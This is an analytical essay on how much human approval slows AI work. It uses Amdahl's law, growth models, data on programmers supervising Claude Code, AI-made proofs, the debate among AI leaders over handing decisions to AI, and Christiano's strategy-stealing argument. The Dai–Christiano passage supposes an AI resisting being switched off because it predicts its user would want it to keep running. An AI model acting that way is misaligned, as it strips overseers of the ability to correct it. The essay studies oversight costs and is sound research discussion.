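The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will replace tool AIs because they are more useful. People want a task done more than they want instructions for doing it. As AI gets faster, the person who approves each step accounts for a growing share of the delay, and eventually of the mistakes.

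Chess went through this change in "advanced chess", where human players used computers to help choose their moves. At first a grandmaster chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also thinks that being able to act makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that researchers adjust as results come in can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. An agent can also always choose to only give advice, as a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

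This last argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. An agent that is better on average could still make rare and disastrous choices. The argument in Gwern's essay also applies less clearly to language models than to trading programs or drones, because language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, which requires no action.

The prediction about demand has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense.

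### What AI had achieved by late 2026

In mathematics, the results mostly support Gwern's view. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a team of agents running its model Claude write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents finished in eleven days, working largely on their own. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

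In the same month, Claude found a new partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to check its work, while the people involved did little more than encourage it.

People contributed more to some other results. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Claude disproved it during the World Cup final. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked with AI for almost a year before their breakthrough on a problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to the software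 developer Simon Willison. OpenAI announced a proof on a related problem, for which its AI used an approach that two human mathematicians had originally developed, according to Scientific American.

A human also guided the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent checks confirmed it within a day.

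In these cases, a person chose the goal and the company could have stopped the work at any time, but the agents often did nearly all of it, so the cases don't fit neatly into either of Sytsma's worlds. If this counts as human direction, people can keep it and still get much more from AI than the 1.9-fold boost in Tool World. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that producing new mathematics may no longer be much of a bottleneck.

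The results are less helpful to Aguirre. An AI that works alone for eleven days on some of the hardest mathematics, and can also do many other jobs, seems to have all three of the properties he doesn't want combined. His liability rules might have stopped Anthropic from running it without a convincing safety case.

A strict means version would forbid proofs like the Riemann proof, even though that proof doesn't make any ordinary question harder to answer. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it unreadable. People know that the hypothesis is true without yet knowing why.

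Software is similar when people can state exactly what they want. A proof in Lean is a computer program, and one line specified the goal for Fermat's Last Theorem. Most programs have no such specification. A hospital's booking system has to suit its patients and staff, so somebody has to try it and decide whether it works well enough. Agents can still write the system, but people have more to do than they would for a proof.

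The best evidence for keeping AI as a tool comes from biology. AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and it has no goals of its own. Researchers also kept control of the work on the lung drug rentosertib and on proteins that protected mice from snake toxins. An agent might plan such experiments better, as Gwern would expect, but cells and patients wouldn't respond any faster. Even if it designed a lung drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need months to learn whether the drug helped patients breathe.

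## How much waiting for human decisions slows AI down

Waiting for human decisions can delay an AI's work, just as waiting for a drug trial can, and a short wait matters more the faster the AI is.

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI can do 95 days of that work a hundred times faster. The AI finishes its part in less than a day, but people still need five days for theirs, so the project takes about six days. If the AI could do all the work at that speed, the project would take one day.

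More generally, let h be the share of the work that has to wait for people, and suppose AI does the rest s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how little adding processors speeds up a program if part of it has to run step by step.

| Share of work that waits for people (h) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster | Limit for any AI |
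|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 5% of the project goes at a human pace, no AI can speed it up more than 20 times. Making a fast AI ten times faster therefore adds little, while cutting the human-paced share to 1% triples the speed-up. Sytsma's RAND model caps researchers' productivity with tools at 1.9 times its usual level, which in effect assumes that at least 53% of research always goes at a human pace.

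The formula assumes the AI is idle while people decide. An AI with other projects can work on those, so its total output may hardly fall even though each project takes longer. But this only helps until people run out of time. A manager who needs an hour for each decision can make about eight a day, and if the AI finishes projects faster than that, a backlog grows.

### Experiments wait too

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some fields, such as particle physics, are short of data. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and habits, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

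Amodei expects AI to get around most of these limits over time. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. If a tenth of the work kept its old pace, even an infinitely fast AI could not speed up the whole by more than that.

Delays like these make waiting for people less important. Suppose experiments take up 10% of a project and can't go any faster, while AI does the rest 100 times faster. The whole project then goes 9.2 times faster. If another 1% of the work has to wait for people, the speed-up falls to 8.4 times, about 8% less. Without the experiments, the same 1% would halve the speed-up, from 100 to 50. People can also make many of their decisions while an experiment is running, without causing any delay. So human approval should slow medicine much less than it slows mathematics or software.

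### The slowest task in an economy

Economists make the same argument about whole economies. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked it out for AI in 2017, and a simple form of their model is

Y = [(1 − h) · s^ρ + h]^(1/ρ)

Y is output relative to its level before AI. AI produces s times as much as before in the tasks it can do, and people produce the same amount as before in the rest, which have weight h. ρ measures how well one task can replace another. When ρ is below zero, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as when a hospital with excellent software still can't perform surgery without a surgeon. At ρ = −1, the equation is identical to the speed-up formula.

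As long as ρ is negative, output can't exceed h^(1/ρ) times its old level, however fast AI becomes. With h at 5%, that limit is 20 times at ρ = −1, 400 times at ρ = −0.5, and 2.7 times at ρ = −3. Nobody knows the right value for an economy full of advanced AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could affect growth, uses one constant value but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably more complex and will change.

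Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the name of one weak-link model to the O-ring, the kind of gasket that failed when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

Later models differ on whether weak links prevent explosive growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by Jones and Tonetti in which growth explodes only if automation removes every weak link. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In both, explosive growth requires machines to keep taking over work that people used to do.

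A rule that people must make certain decisions sets a minimum for h. The economist Pascual Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the economy does ever more of that task, or if the value of doing a little more of it rises without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies his definition to physical work. With unlimited computing power, people are sure to keep some of this work if the cost of automating at least one essential physical task is infinite. A legal ban on automating a decision would have much the same effect as an infinite cost.

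Human approval is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense if every new factory needs its own permit, but not if a single law covers all factories, because legislators don't have to do more work as the number of factories grows. A restriction therefore slows growth much less if people decide about kinds of action than if they decide about each action.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also argues that the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation, limits growth. *GATE* doesn't yet include rules that reserve jobs such as judge and lawyer for people, so it can't estimate what those rules would cost. The best evidence comes from programmers, who already supervise AI agents all day.

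### How programmers supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. People who had used it fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session.

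Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people on around their tenth session. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they stop checking every action and instead watch for signs of trouble.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model can finish a five-hour task in much less time. Anthropic still concludes that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The turn lengths are already out of date, since the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked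 for eleven days.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain much of both changes. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asking for approval only 11% of the time. Much of the waiting therefore happens because people haven't yet explained what they want, so abolishing approvals wouldn't remove it.

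Constant permission requests can also make each approval less meaningful. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of requests, and over time they stop looking closely at what they approve. At that rate, a user asked 200 times would refuse 14 requests. Those refusals may be valuable, but a tired user will also approve some requests that deserved refusal. The agent still has to wait for each answer, even when the user puts little judgement into it.

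Reviewing finished code also takes time. In 2025 Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, used data on more than 10,000 developers to compare teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes into their programs, but their reviews took 91% longer. This was only a comparison between teams, so AI may not have caused all of the delay. But it could have, because reviewing is extra work that grows with the amount of code AI writes. In the formula, h is a fixed share of the original work, so it doesn't account for this growth.

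In an early 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. With AI they took 19% longer, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The reviewing time is more useful as a rough guide. If people had to spend a tenth of a project's original length on reviews, no AI could speed the project up more than tenfold.

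### Does the reviewer improve the result?

Human review does not reliably improve decisions, which makes it harder to justify. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The combination did worst, relative to the better of the two, on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

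In a 2024 trial, fifty doctors worked through diagnostic case histories, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76% on their reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. Access helped little, apparently because the doctors often failed to use GPT-4 well.

Both results concern older AI, and as AI improves, reviewers will probably make the answer worse on more tasks. This is a good reason not to have a doctor approve every diagnosis, but it is a poor argument against the restriction. A doctor who is worse than AI at recognising lupus can still tell whether her patient is breathing. She also has a reason to ask him what he wants, even if the AI can predict his answer better than she can.

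### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, AI hardly has to wait for anything. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

That left roughly 400 for people to read. If each took a referee two weeks, a single referee would need about 15 years, but 400 referees would need only two weeks. The wait depends on how many people are qualified to help and how easily they can divide the work.

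OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign in the steps of a proof but not in the statement of the theorem, because it only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written.

It is easy to write down the wrong statement. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and so does dividing any ordinary number by zero. These conventions save trouble elsewhere, but a mathematician who forgets them can state a theorem that doesn't mean what she thinks. In November 2025 an AI made by the company Harmonic correctly proved a much easier version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement it proved followed one of Erdős's own papers, where he had left out a condition that he included elsewhere.

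People can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in minutes because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about newer mathematical objects may depend on hundreds of lines of definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means. Mathematicians can reuse definitions once they trust them, so there is less to check in fields where others have already done this work.

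Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking its statement, but AI can shorten that time too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A mathematician reading 1,000 lines per working day would need about 70 years for the first version and about 15 weeks for the second.

Under either limit on results, mathematicians could use the Riemann hypothesis as soon as a computer had checked the proof and people had checked the statement. Under the strict limit on means, they would have to wait until somebody understood the proof. With the first version of the proof, that wait would have eliminated the speed-up.

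### Steps, outcomes and goals

The size of h depends mostly on what people insist on deciding. They can approve each step an AI takes, approve the finished result, or only set the goal. The table gives rough guesses for a programming task that would take a person five hours, assuming AI does its share 100 times faster.

| What people decide | Time they need | h | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step: 200 approvals of 15 seconds | 50 minutes | 17% | 5.7 |
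| The outcome: reading and testing the result | 15 minutes | 5% | 17 |
| The goal: writing a clear request | 3 minutes | 1% | 50 |

The estimate of the time people spend approving outcomes may be too low for complicated software, since METR's programmers spent closer to a tenth of their time on reviews. In practice, people who approve the outcome also have to set the goal, so the times for the two tasks should be added together.

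When a computer checks a proof, people only need to check the statement being proved, which takes almost no time. Mathematicians in Britain had planned a five-year project to formalise much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A full day spent checking the one-line statement would have taken less than 0.1% of that time. Even with that delay, an AI 100 times faster than people would have sped the project up more than 90 times. In medicine, people already wait months for a trial's outcome, so having a person read the results adds very little to the wait.

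Requiring approval makes more sense if people choose which steps need it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions would stop once or twice, and the approvals would take less than a minute instead of 50 minutes. Claude classified about a million actions to produce the estimate and may have missed some irreversible ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, but they can't undo uploading someone's mind if the procedure destroys the brain.

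The restriction doesn't require anyone to approve ordinary steps. ARC's chain of successors also causes no delay, because the AI only predicts the successors' verdicts. If an AI under the human-lives version rarely needs to do anything exotic, h could be well below 1%.

The restriction may make some reviews faster. People can quickly check whether a patient is healthy or a bridge is standing, but they could argue for years about whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original. A developer who allowed changes beyond human concepts but still wanted people to approve every outcome would have to wait for them to settle such questions.

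Under the strict means version, h would also include the time people need to understand each method. If they needed a year to understand what AI worked out in a day, making the AI ten times faster would barely reduce the total time.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about which decisions people should keep. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard. He said the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He thinks people in the industry expect this because they believe it is inevitable, and that they don't necessarily think it is good. Ball adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*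 (2026), in which he stresses that the opinions are his own.

Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. These employees argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less. Similarly, if AI becomes better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, they think refusing it control would be irrational or even unethical.

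This argument is strong where delay kills people and success is easy to measure. A self-driving car that had to wait for human approval before braking would be useless. But nobody can collect accident statistics on whether people survive being uploaded, or on whether a galaxy full of digital minds is good, so AI's track record alone can't establish that it decides such questions better than people do.

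Rival executives objected to any handover of society to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept one, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Their position doesn't depend on people making better decisions than AI, because someone can reasonably want to choose her own government even if an AI would choose a more competent one.

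Amodei agrees, at least in public. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions by a central authority wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He and Altman both called AI taking charge of society "a terrible idea".

Amodei defends letting AI complete whole tasks, though Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him calling his view mixed. He thinks that giving AI more freedom in driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software is often clearly desirable and will save many lives. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he might accept slowing some uses of AI so that people have time to adapt to job losses, and restricting how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

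A society can reserve decisions about how it governs itself for people without slowing much else down, because it makes far fewer of them than its machines make in a day. The limit on AI that builds AI would cause more delay. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). At 90%, if the rest took people as long as before, coding could go at most ten times faster, and any further gain would require people to do less. Amodei wants people to keep supervising this work because AI might otherwise improve faster than they can control or adapt to.

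Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. The complaint is fair, since all these companies sell agents that do more and more without asking. Amodei's critics also have a reasonable complaint, because he has previously said that people will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and suggested that AI might one day distribute economic resources. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

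OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen if one didn't.

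Roughly, OpenAI's proposal would limit s, while requiring human approval sets a minimum for h. A limit on s sacrifices little speed if people already have to approve the results. With h at 5%, an AI 1,000 times faster than people speeds work up about 20 times, and an AI 100 times faster than people speeds it up about 17 times. If people only set goals, the same limit would sacrifice much more speed. The comparison is imperfect because a more capable AI can also do things that a slower one could never do.

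Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that any of these companies has a real alternative to a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. He knows of only one other plan that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. He also quotes "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who thinks organisations tend to hand more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original aims. On a smaller scale, programmers who approve 93% of requests with less and less attention could end up handing over most decisions without choosing to, even though they still have the right to refuse.

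Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears a world that still has clouds, trees and cats, but in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. Everyone in that world could be alive and well, so the human-lives version of the restriction would allow it. To prevent it, people would need something closer to the means version, at least for the systems that govern them. They would have to wait until they understood each new system before letting AI use it.

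## Whether restricted AI can keep pace with unrestricted rivals

The delay from waiting for people matters more when a rival's AI doesn't wait. If an unrestricted rival outgrows a developer that accepts the restriction, the rival will settle the questions that the developer's AI was leaving for future people to decide. ARC hopes to avoid this with an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

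### Why a majority might keep its share

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Christiano hopes that people would then decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are used, on average. They could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, there is no reason to expect the AI to end up with more influence than any one group.

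The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of about the same size could use a similar one and gain about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no sure way to win, because if there were one, the first player could have used it herself.

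Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* proves a version of the argument. Players compete for shares that always add up to 1, and the rules treat everyone alike. If a coalition knows how its opponents choose their actions and contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

The coalition forms k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing group. Each team independently copies the opponents' way of choosing. Because the rules are symmetric, the opponents and each team have the same expected share, which can't be more than 1/k. In Christiano's example, k is 100.

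The theorem gives no guarantee for a minority. Taylor also shows that in some symmetric games a bare majority can take almost everything. In one such game, each player names a number between 1 and 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will share the prize with almost no one else.

Taylor points out that copying is also harder in the real world, because a good strategy depends on where you are and what you have. If a rival gets rich by mining copper on its land, you can't do the same on land that has none.

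Christiano thinks copying works best for gathering resources, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and put the profits in a different bank account. It works less well in a setting like a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one side. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

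### Copying a plan that nobody understands

In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argues that an AI can't both respect its user's limits and compete with an AI that has no such user. People overlook strategies that are too subtle or complicated for them, and if the AI ignores those strategies too, a rival can take advantage of the omission.

He compares the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. Knowing that your opponent is getting the better position doesn't help. You would have to let your own program choose every move, with winning as its only aim, and give up any preferences about how to win. Advanced chess players found something similar when their own choices became the main source of mistakes.

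Christiano replies that the AI would find good plans by whatever procedure its rival used, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it. Its user might be wrong about cars, so instead of telling it to start a car company, she would ask it to make money and keep her in control of the business and its profits, or simply to gather influence that she can use later.

Dai objected that Christiano had earlier written about much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning of "preferences" to argue that AI would be safe and a broad one to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that narrow learners were only meant as a step in training. The AI people finally deploy would learn from a smarter AI, which would take into account everything unaligned AIs know when judging which resources are useful.

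He also explained that he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want if she had thought the matter through. For example, a user whose AI runs a huge company may be unable to tell whether she is still in control of it. She wants to be, so the AI should go by what she would conclude if she understood the situation.

This makes it easier to see how an AI could compete, but less clear how people could check it. Dai noticed that such an AI might resist being switched off if it thought, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano conceded that people may want AI to always accept correction, even when they wouldn't prefer this on reflection. The restriction is a similar rule, because it applies even when the AI predicts that people would later approve of breaking it.

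Dai also draws a more useful distinction here, between understanding a plan and evaluating it. A person who understands a plan knows the reasons for it. She can evaluate a plan without knowing why it works, by taking part in a procedure that scores it, perhaps with help from other AIs. Dai thinks an AI limited to plans people can understand can't match a superhuman strategy, but one limited to plans people can evaluate might. These two limits are close to the strict and looser readings of the means version.

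### Where the restriction helps a rival

Six of the eleven failures Christiano lists would be much the same with or without the restriction: AI that nobody can align, values that drift over generations, institutions with their own agendas, threats during bargaining, rivals that coordinate more easily around simple goals, and strange effects if we live in a simulation. The restriction worsens the other five, two of which concern persuasion.

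People need air, food and working ecosystems, but an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't. It could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat. However, Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they may turn out to be more fragile than people.

As a last resort, he suggests putting people into storage and reviving them when the danger is over. He thinks this almost certainly won't be necessary and that most people would hate it. Under either limit on results, a restricted AI couldn't do this if storage left it unclear whether the people were alive. It also couldn't keep uploaded copies of them as a backup. It could still build shelters and develop vaccines, and an exception for emergencies would allow storage for people who wanted it.

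A rival can also attack people by persuading them. If an AI does whatever its user wants, the rival can change what the user wants instead of killing them. The user could refuse to talk to anyone except under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects people to find this much harder than staying physically safe. Some ideas also spread more easily than others. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win more converts than a subtle set of values, and people with subtle values can't copy that success.

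The restriction keeps people vulnerable to persuasion for longer, because they remain in charge while they deliberate and can't have the radical brain enhancement that might make them harder to fool. Neither limit on results prevents the persuasion, since someone persuaded to join a strange movement is still clearly alive and well.

A rival can also gain an advantage by not caring whether the world survives, since it can take risks that other people won't. Christiano doesn't think this matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. But the strict means version adds to the risks that only a rival will take. For example, a rival could switch on a self-copying factory that no engineer understands. If the factory has a 99% chance of working, the rival will probably gain years on a developer whose engineers are still studying the plans, but everyone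 may suffer if it fails.

Finally, people care about more than their influence over the distant future. Christiano imagines that the AI with 1% of the resources uses all of them to gain influence, while people use only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI might then end up with 10% of the influence. The majority would lose this influence only once, and could win some of it back, for instance by taxing savings.

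He is less sure about preferences over how people acquire resources. If people have strong scruples about this, a rival without any could keep pulling ahead unless the majority agrees to stop it. The means version is a scruple of this sort. Dai adds that a rival might choose strategies that cause a lot of suffering so that decent people can't copy them. Christiano isn't sure this is possible. A rival of restricted AI would have a similar reason to use exotic methods, but it would gain from them only if they worked about as well as ordinary ones.

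### Does the assumption survive the restriction?

Strategy stealing is about gathering influence, so the restriction matters only where it forbids something that helps an AI gather it. The strict means version forbids a great deal of this, because the best chip design, factory layout or investment plan may be one that nobody understands. An AI that had to give up all such designs and plans could not match a rival that used them. Letting people rely on successful trials would solve much of the problem for chips and factories. It wouldn't help with a plan for winning a war, because nobody can fight the same war repeatedly to test it.

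The assumption mostly holds under the human-lives version. Uploading a woman doesn't help her mine copper, and her AI can mine it by any method that leaves her and her neighbours as they are. Banning uploads would be a serious handicap only if uploads made the best workers or generals, but AI designed for those jobs would probably do them better.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) gives a reason why people don't have to change to compete. He separates labour from the values that direct it. For example, when parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work and the parents supply the values. Carlsmith expects biological people to be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, but their values could still compete if capable AI worked for them.

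The results version is harder to judge because it applies to the machines as well as the people. If nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, a strict reading forbids that machine even far from any people. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious. If people can't settle this, a restricted AI might have to do without the most capable machines, and it would then fall behind about as badly as under a strict ban on incomprehensible means.

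### Performance, cost and date

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) divides competitiveness into three parts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can create it as soon as its rivals or not much later.

Which of these matters most depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo describes three futures, which he offers as illustrations and not as forecasts:

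- One AI project improves so quickly that it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The date is then nearly all that matters. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price will lose if it takes 100 days longer.
- Billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades. Nobody gains much by being first, but small differences in performance and cost have plenty of time to add up.
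- Several factions scheme against each other for almost a decade. The faction with the best AI advisers wins, even if a richer faction has cheaper ones.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each version of the restriction would affect an AI.

| Version | Performance | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict means version | Much worse, since people must understand every method | High, since people must study each one | Late, and later with each new method |
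| Looser means version | Nearly as good where trials are possible | Adds the price of trials | Late by the length of each trial |
| Results version | Good only if the best machines clearly have no minds | High if developers must prove this | Could wait indefinitely for a theory of consciousness |
| Human-lives version | Nearly as good | Adds the price of protecting people | A little late |

All the versions could also be delayed because developers need honest answers from the AI to check that it is obeying, and the problem of getting them, known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is still unsolved. A developer who insisted on solving it first might wait for years, though any rival who wanted trustworthy AI would have the same problem.

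Kokotajlo assesses a related proposal, AI that deliberately avoids a large impact on the world. He expects it to be cheap and fairly quick to develop, and good enough for a gradual economic takeover. It would do badly in the conflict between factions, because a leader's adviser is useless if it can't change anything. The human-lives version has an advantage here because it lets an adviser have an enormous impact on everything except what people are. Under the strict means version, a leader would have to understand each piece of advice before taking it, while her opponent did whatever his AI recommended.

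Kokotajlo also worries more generally that in any race, at least one unaligned AI will be willing to cut ethical corners that aligned AI won't. The advantage from this may be small. If so, it would matter only when competition is extremely intense, and corner-cutting AIs would need time to win. He therefore suggests hoping for a moderately urgent race, with enough time to align AI but not enough for ruthless designs to outcompete the others.

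### What safety training does to current models

No experiment seems to have measured what this restriction would do to an AI's ability to compete. The nearest evidence concerns the "alignment tax", the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to be safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = test score before safety training − test score after

The amount of performance lost to alignment varies a lot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares two small models at a weak and a strong alignment setting. Moving from the weak to the strong setting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen lost about two points and Llama hardly changed. On a test of truthfulness, Qwen gained about five points and Llama about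 seven.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey defines this loss as inevitable, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic text to a model's early training, which improved its alignment and affected its general capabilities only marginally.

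These measurements are of little use for judging the restriction. They cover skills that a model loses as a side effect of training, but an AI could obey the restriction without losing any skill, just as a surgeon who refuses to perform a certain operation is no worse at the others. The restriction's main disadvantage is that the AI isn't allowed to carry out some plans, which exam scores don't measure. The side effects could still matter if, for example, training against exotic changes to people made a model too cautious about ordinary brain surgery.

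Researchers could run a better test with today's agents. They could have two copies of a model manage rival firms in a simulated economy, forbid one copy from using methods its human partners can't explain, and see how quickly it falls behind. A second trial could limit only what happens to the simulated people.

### How long would a 99-to-1 lead last?

Suppose both sides grow at steady rates, but the rival grows faster by d a year. If the restricted side starts with 99 times as much, then after t years it has 99 · e^(−dt) times as much. The two are equal after

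t = ln(99)/d

years. If d is 3.8 percentage points, the average gap between Sytsma's economies with and without AI agents, the lead lasts about 121 years. At 25 points, a gap that appeared in his model when agents did nearly all the research, it lasts about 18. These rates are only illustrations, because Sytsma was comparing agents with tools and not restricted AI with unrestricted AI.

| Rival's growth advantage | Years until a 99-to-1 lead is gone | Years until a 90-to-10 lead is gone |
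|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4,600 | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 460 | 220 |
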